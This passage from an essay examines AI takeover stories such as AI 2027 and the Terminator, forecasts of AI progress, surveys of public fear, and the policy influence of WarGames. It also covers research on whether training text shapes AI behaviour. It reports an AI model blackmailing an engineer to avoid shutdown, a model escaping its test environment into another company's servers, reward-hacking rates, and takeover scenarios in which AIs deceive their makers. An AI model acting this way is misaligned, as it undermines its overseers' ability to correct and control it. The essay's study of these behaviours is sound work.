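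Readers of Astral Codex Ten also argued at length about persuasion in the comments on Alexander's review. One observed that a machine can't become arbitrarily good at manipulating people without practice, and that it can practise only as fast as it can try things on them. *AI 2027* had anticipated something like this objection. Its Agent-5 doesn't hypnotise anybody, and *AI 2027* says the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a good defence, because officials in the story already want to do what Agent-5 recommends.

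Another reader doubted that hundreds of thousands of copies would act as one, since two copies of the chess engine Stockfish will play to beat each other. But Stockfish has only ever had to win for its own side, while Agent-4's copies have trained in huge teams. Agent-4's creators expect such a group to protect itself for the same reasons that human organisations do.

The most common reply to objections about particular steps is that the exact route doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to dropping an ice cube into hot water, where nobody can predict the path of a single molecule but everyone knows the ice will melt. *AI 2027* makes a similar point about the moves of a far better chess player. It doesn't insist on its own version and invites readers to write others. But it also argues that the project would have lost most of its value if it had only asserted that a clever machine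 would find a way, because writing out the steps taught the team a good deal about what such a machine would need.

The reply is partly right about probability. A story with five uncertain steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of coming true, so the failure of one story does little to weaken the general claim. If there were ten quite different plans, each with a one in ten chance of working, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be 65%.

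But the plans in these stories aren't independent. Three of the six need a biological weapon that works without a full trial, and every machine that plans to outlive us needs someone or something to keep the power on. If the chance of making such a weapon is 20%, the chance that at least one of ten plans that need it will succeed is at most 20%. The ice cube comparison works only if you already accept that the machine's advantage is like heat, which always flows the same way.

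The slower stories avoid this problem by having people supply what the machine lacks. That makes the stories harder to dismiss, but it also gives people years to refuse.

### Five months ahead of the story

*AI 2027* gives dates, so its authors can check their predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Even so, their forecasts moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

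Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

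All of them now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they say they hurried to publish and may have made some errors.

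Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks they have overreacted a little. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The writer Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of real research tasks AI could finish four times in five grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had implied.

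METR's estimate and Naam's figures measure different things, so both could be right. AI can greatly speed up a company's research while still failing at long, messy jobs. Both measures concern research, but the other half of the plot depends on robots. Companies look likely to ship about 54,000 humanoid robots in all of 2026, while Agent-5's factories are supposed to be making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

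## What have these stories done to public opinion, policy and AI systems?

Far more people have heard of the Terminator than have read *AI 2027*. After four decades of such films, surveys find considerable fear of AI, but it is much harder to show that the films caused it.

### What surveys and experiments have found

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who sorted stories about AI into four hopes and four fears, also tested these eight ideas on the public. With Kate Coughlan, they surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population and published the results as "Scary Robots" (2019). Respondents were more excited than worried about only two of the ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Overall, respondents had heard most about machines taking over work, and next most about AI becoming too powerful.

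Worry about AI has grown in the United States since then. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Films are an unlikely cause of the change, because Hollywood was portraying hostile robots long before 2021, whereas ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among people who rated AI's risks as high, the most common reason given was that AI would weaken people's abilities and relationships, which is closer to Forster's *The Machine Stops* than to Skynet.

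Studies comparing people who have seen many robot films with people who have seen few have had mixed results. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Neither result shows how the films affected viewers, since people who like robots may choose to watch more robot films.

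An experiment avoids this by choosing at random who sees the story. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015) had 75 people meet a humanlike robot. Those who had just read a short science fiction story found the robot less eerie than those who had read a leaflet or nothing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested news headlines instead of fiction in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. So a few alarming words can change people's answers minutes later. A better test would show *The Terminator* to a random half of a large group and question everyone a year afterwards, but nobody seems to have tried it.

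### The Terminator as an argument

AI researchers have complained about Terminator imagery for years. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that he had lost count of the articles about AI risk illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He thought such pictures made people worry about consciousness, malice and robots, which were the wrong things to worry about. He argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection, not a body. He still assumes that the smarter side wins, and his version of the assumption is stronger because the machine has no army.

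Other writers use the films to dismiss the fear altogether. In *Waiting for Skynet* (2018), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls Skynet a caricature and regrets that its plot has gone from "enjoyable kitsch to a matter for serious debate". He says people will decide what algorithms do because people write them. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) also links critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. The paper compares the manifesto with texts from two other camps, MIRI, which fears human extinction, and a research institute concerned with present harms. It concludes that all three tend to treat the future as settled, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider.

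In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the American columnist Rich Lowry (2026) offered *The Terminator* as a reason not to worry. Everyone has seen how it ends, he wrote in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, so we are unlikely to be foolish enough to give an AI custody of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement in November 2024 that human beings should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is some evidence for this. But hostile AIs don't need missiles, and they don't use them in most of the recent forecast scenarios.

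Lowry makes a better argument when he asks how a machine without a body would act in the physical world and suggests that people could unplug it, though Timothy B. Lee and Jeffrey Heninger had already developed this objection in more detail. He also doubts that software that gets basic sums wrong could organise an apocalypse, but this point is weak because an AI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry that same year.

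Eliezer Yudkowsky described the underlying mistake in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI know it is fiction, but they reason as if it were a case from history. Historical cases are evidence because they happened, but a film's writer decides everything, including who wins, so its outcome is no evidence of what would really happen. Yudkowsky thought that even sceptical discussions suffer, because people start from the film, argue about how far reality would depart from it, and neglect the possibilities that nobody has filmed.

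The essay's argument applies to both sides. Neither Skynet's appearance on screen nor its silliness affects how likely a machine war is. By the same standard, the story of Sable, in the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, isn't evidence that a machine would win, and they offer it only as an illustration. Stories can still suggest possibilities that people then check by other means, as the stories about food, fuel and factories do.

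People probably turn to films because they have so little else to go on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimists' and pessimists' arguments about extinction and found that the arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Films give vivid answers to both of the disputed questions.

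### What *WarGames* did in Washington

*WarGames* is the best-known case of a film about a dangerous computer affecting policy. In it, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, President Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it came out. On 8 June 1983 (MEL Magazine's date), he described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

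Most versions of this story, including a summary by West Point's Modern War Institute, come from one writer, the journalist Fred Kaplan, so it is worth checking. The strongest evidence is the role of Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey passed Reagan's question to Latham, who then became the directive's main author.

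The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives other reasons. It cites foreign spies who intercept messages or break into computers and, more briefly, terrorists and criminals. It also orders officials to continue work begun under PD-24, a directive from Jimmy Carter's presidency. The published text doesn't mention the film, but a presidential directive would be unlikely to cite one, and censors removed at least one paragraph.

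The film most likely sped up a policy that specialists already wanted. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes had consulted one of those specialists, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into military computers connected to a network. The film brought his warning to the president sixteen years later.

The directive didn't last in its original form. It put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Kaplan describes how Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, got a law passed that overrode the directive. A 1984 House committee report on computer crime called the film a realistic picture of what a home computer could do by telephone. The historian Stephanie Schulte, whose research Electronic Book Review discusses,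 calls the reaction to the film a "media panic" because every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could really happen.

Reagan had asked his staff whether someone could break in, so their response dealt with the danger from the film's teenage hacker. The published directive contains nothing about the film's other danger, the computer that controls the missiles.

Forty years later, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. Its villain is an AI called the Entity. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that they had watched the film together, and that Biden saw plenty more to worry about if he wasn't worried already. The evidence that the film changed policy is weaker than for *WarGames*, because Biden's staff had been negotiating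 safety commitments with AI companies before it came out, and Reed mentioned it as one influence among several. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Officials have also borrowed language from films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", meaning weapons that can make life-or-death decisions before anyone has agreed on the rules for them.

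### "Skynet Day"

News broke on 22 July 2026 that one of OpenAI's models had escaped its test environment and got into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said it was the first incident of its kind. People soon called the date "Skynet Day". Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that tests AI for dangerous abilities, recalled telling his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident" (Associated Press, carried by WTOP, 2026).

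The name caught on because a machine had done something its makers neither ordered nor expected, and most people already had a word for that. *Terminator 2* dates Skynet's awakening to 29 August 1997, so it was natural to want a date for the real-life equivalent.

In most other respects the comparison is misleading. Unlike Skynet, OpenAI's model had no weapons. Nobody died, and a machine can break into a company's computers without being self-aware or wanting to harm anyone. The incident was more like the opening of Gwern Branwen's story about Clippy, or of Yudkowsky and Soares's about Sable, where an AI that owns nothing gets out onto the internet. It is evidence that this first step is possible, but not much evidence about whether a machine could go on to acquire laboratories or factories, as the later steps require.

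The name could also make people complacent. Anyone who expects Skynet may conclude that nothing serious has happened if no missiles have been launched. WTOP's article itself cautions that the films' Skynet is not at hand, but more people will remember the nickname than the caution.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about hostile machines may also affect how real AI systems behave. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, including novels, film reviews and essays about AI takeover. Its makers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. If the text it first learned from mostly depicts AIs as treacherous, the model might learn that AIs behave treacherously. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misaligned" means pursuing goals that the makers didn't intend.

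In an early test at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents stating that Claude, the company's AI, often cheats to get a high score (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). The documents discussed cheating but never showed how to do it. In the largest model, cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, while documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. Another large model didn't change as expected. The worst effects disappeared after realistic further training.

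*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) went further by training four fairly small models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, adapted from *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any assistant training. The researchers wrote the extra training documents to match the scenarios they took from articles, so the scenarios from a textbook are the fairer test.

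| What the model had read | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI did make the models behave worse in these tests, but the tests don't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed text about villains such as HAL 9000 along with news reports and research papers, about 9% of the text in all. Adding more documents about hostile AI made little difference, perhaps because the web already contains plenty. After assistant training, the model trained on these extra documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that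 has learned what it looks like.

Choosing between two written answers is also much easier for a model than behaving well in practice. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described giving 230,000 of the same documents to a larger model and then training it to reason. The good and bad documents still had opposite effects on multiple-choice questions. The differences were small and inconsistent in realistic conversations, and they disappeared on average when the model carried out tasks on its own. OpenAI left out safety training, so the experiment shows only that reasoning training can weaken or remove the effect.

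Anthropic blames science fiction more directly. In 2025 tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do, and that it "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction. They found that a model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a character. But they didn't remove science fiction from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped, so its role remains a plausible guess.

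To counter this, Anthropic had a model write stories about AIs that behave admirably, and trained Claude on them along with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. Because the stories and documents were used together, it's unclear how much of the drop came from the stories. Other training also helped, especially examples in which Claude advises people with ethical problems. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

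Removing evil robots from the training data would not be enough, because models also learn from stories about people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after insults was under 1%. The model picked up habits mostly from characters who resembled it, so a helpful person who turns nasty may be a worse influence than Skynet.

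A small amount of later training may undo the effect of what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a huge number of documents about shipping dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter even when it costs money. The model then chose ships by the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 2% of the later training examples (164 of 8,192) changed to favour profit, the second model did so 13% of the time. In conversation, it praised the charter as warmly as the first.

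All these experiments are about what a machine would try to do, not whether it would succeed. Takeover stories also teach that the smarter side usually wins, and a model that learned that lesson might be more willing to try. None of these researchers tested whether this happens.
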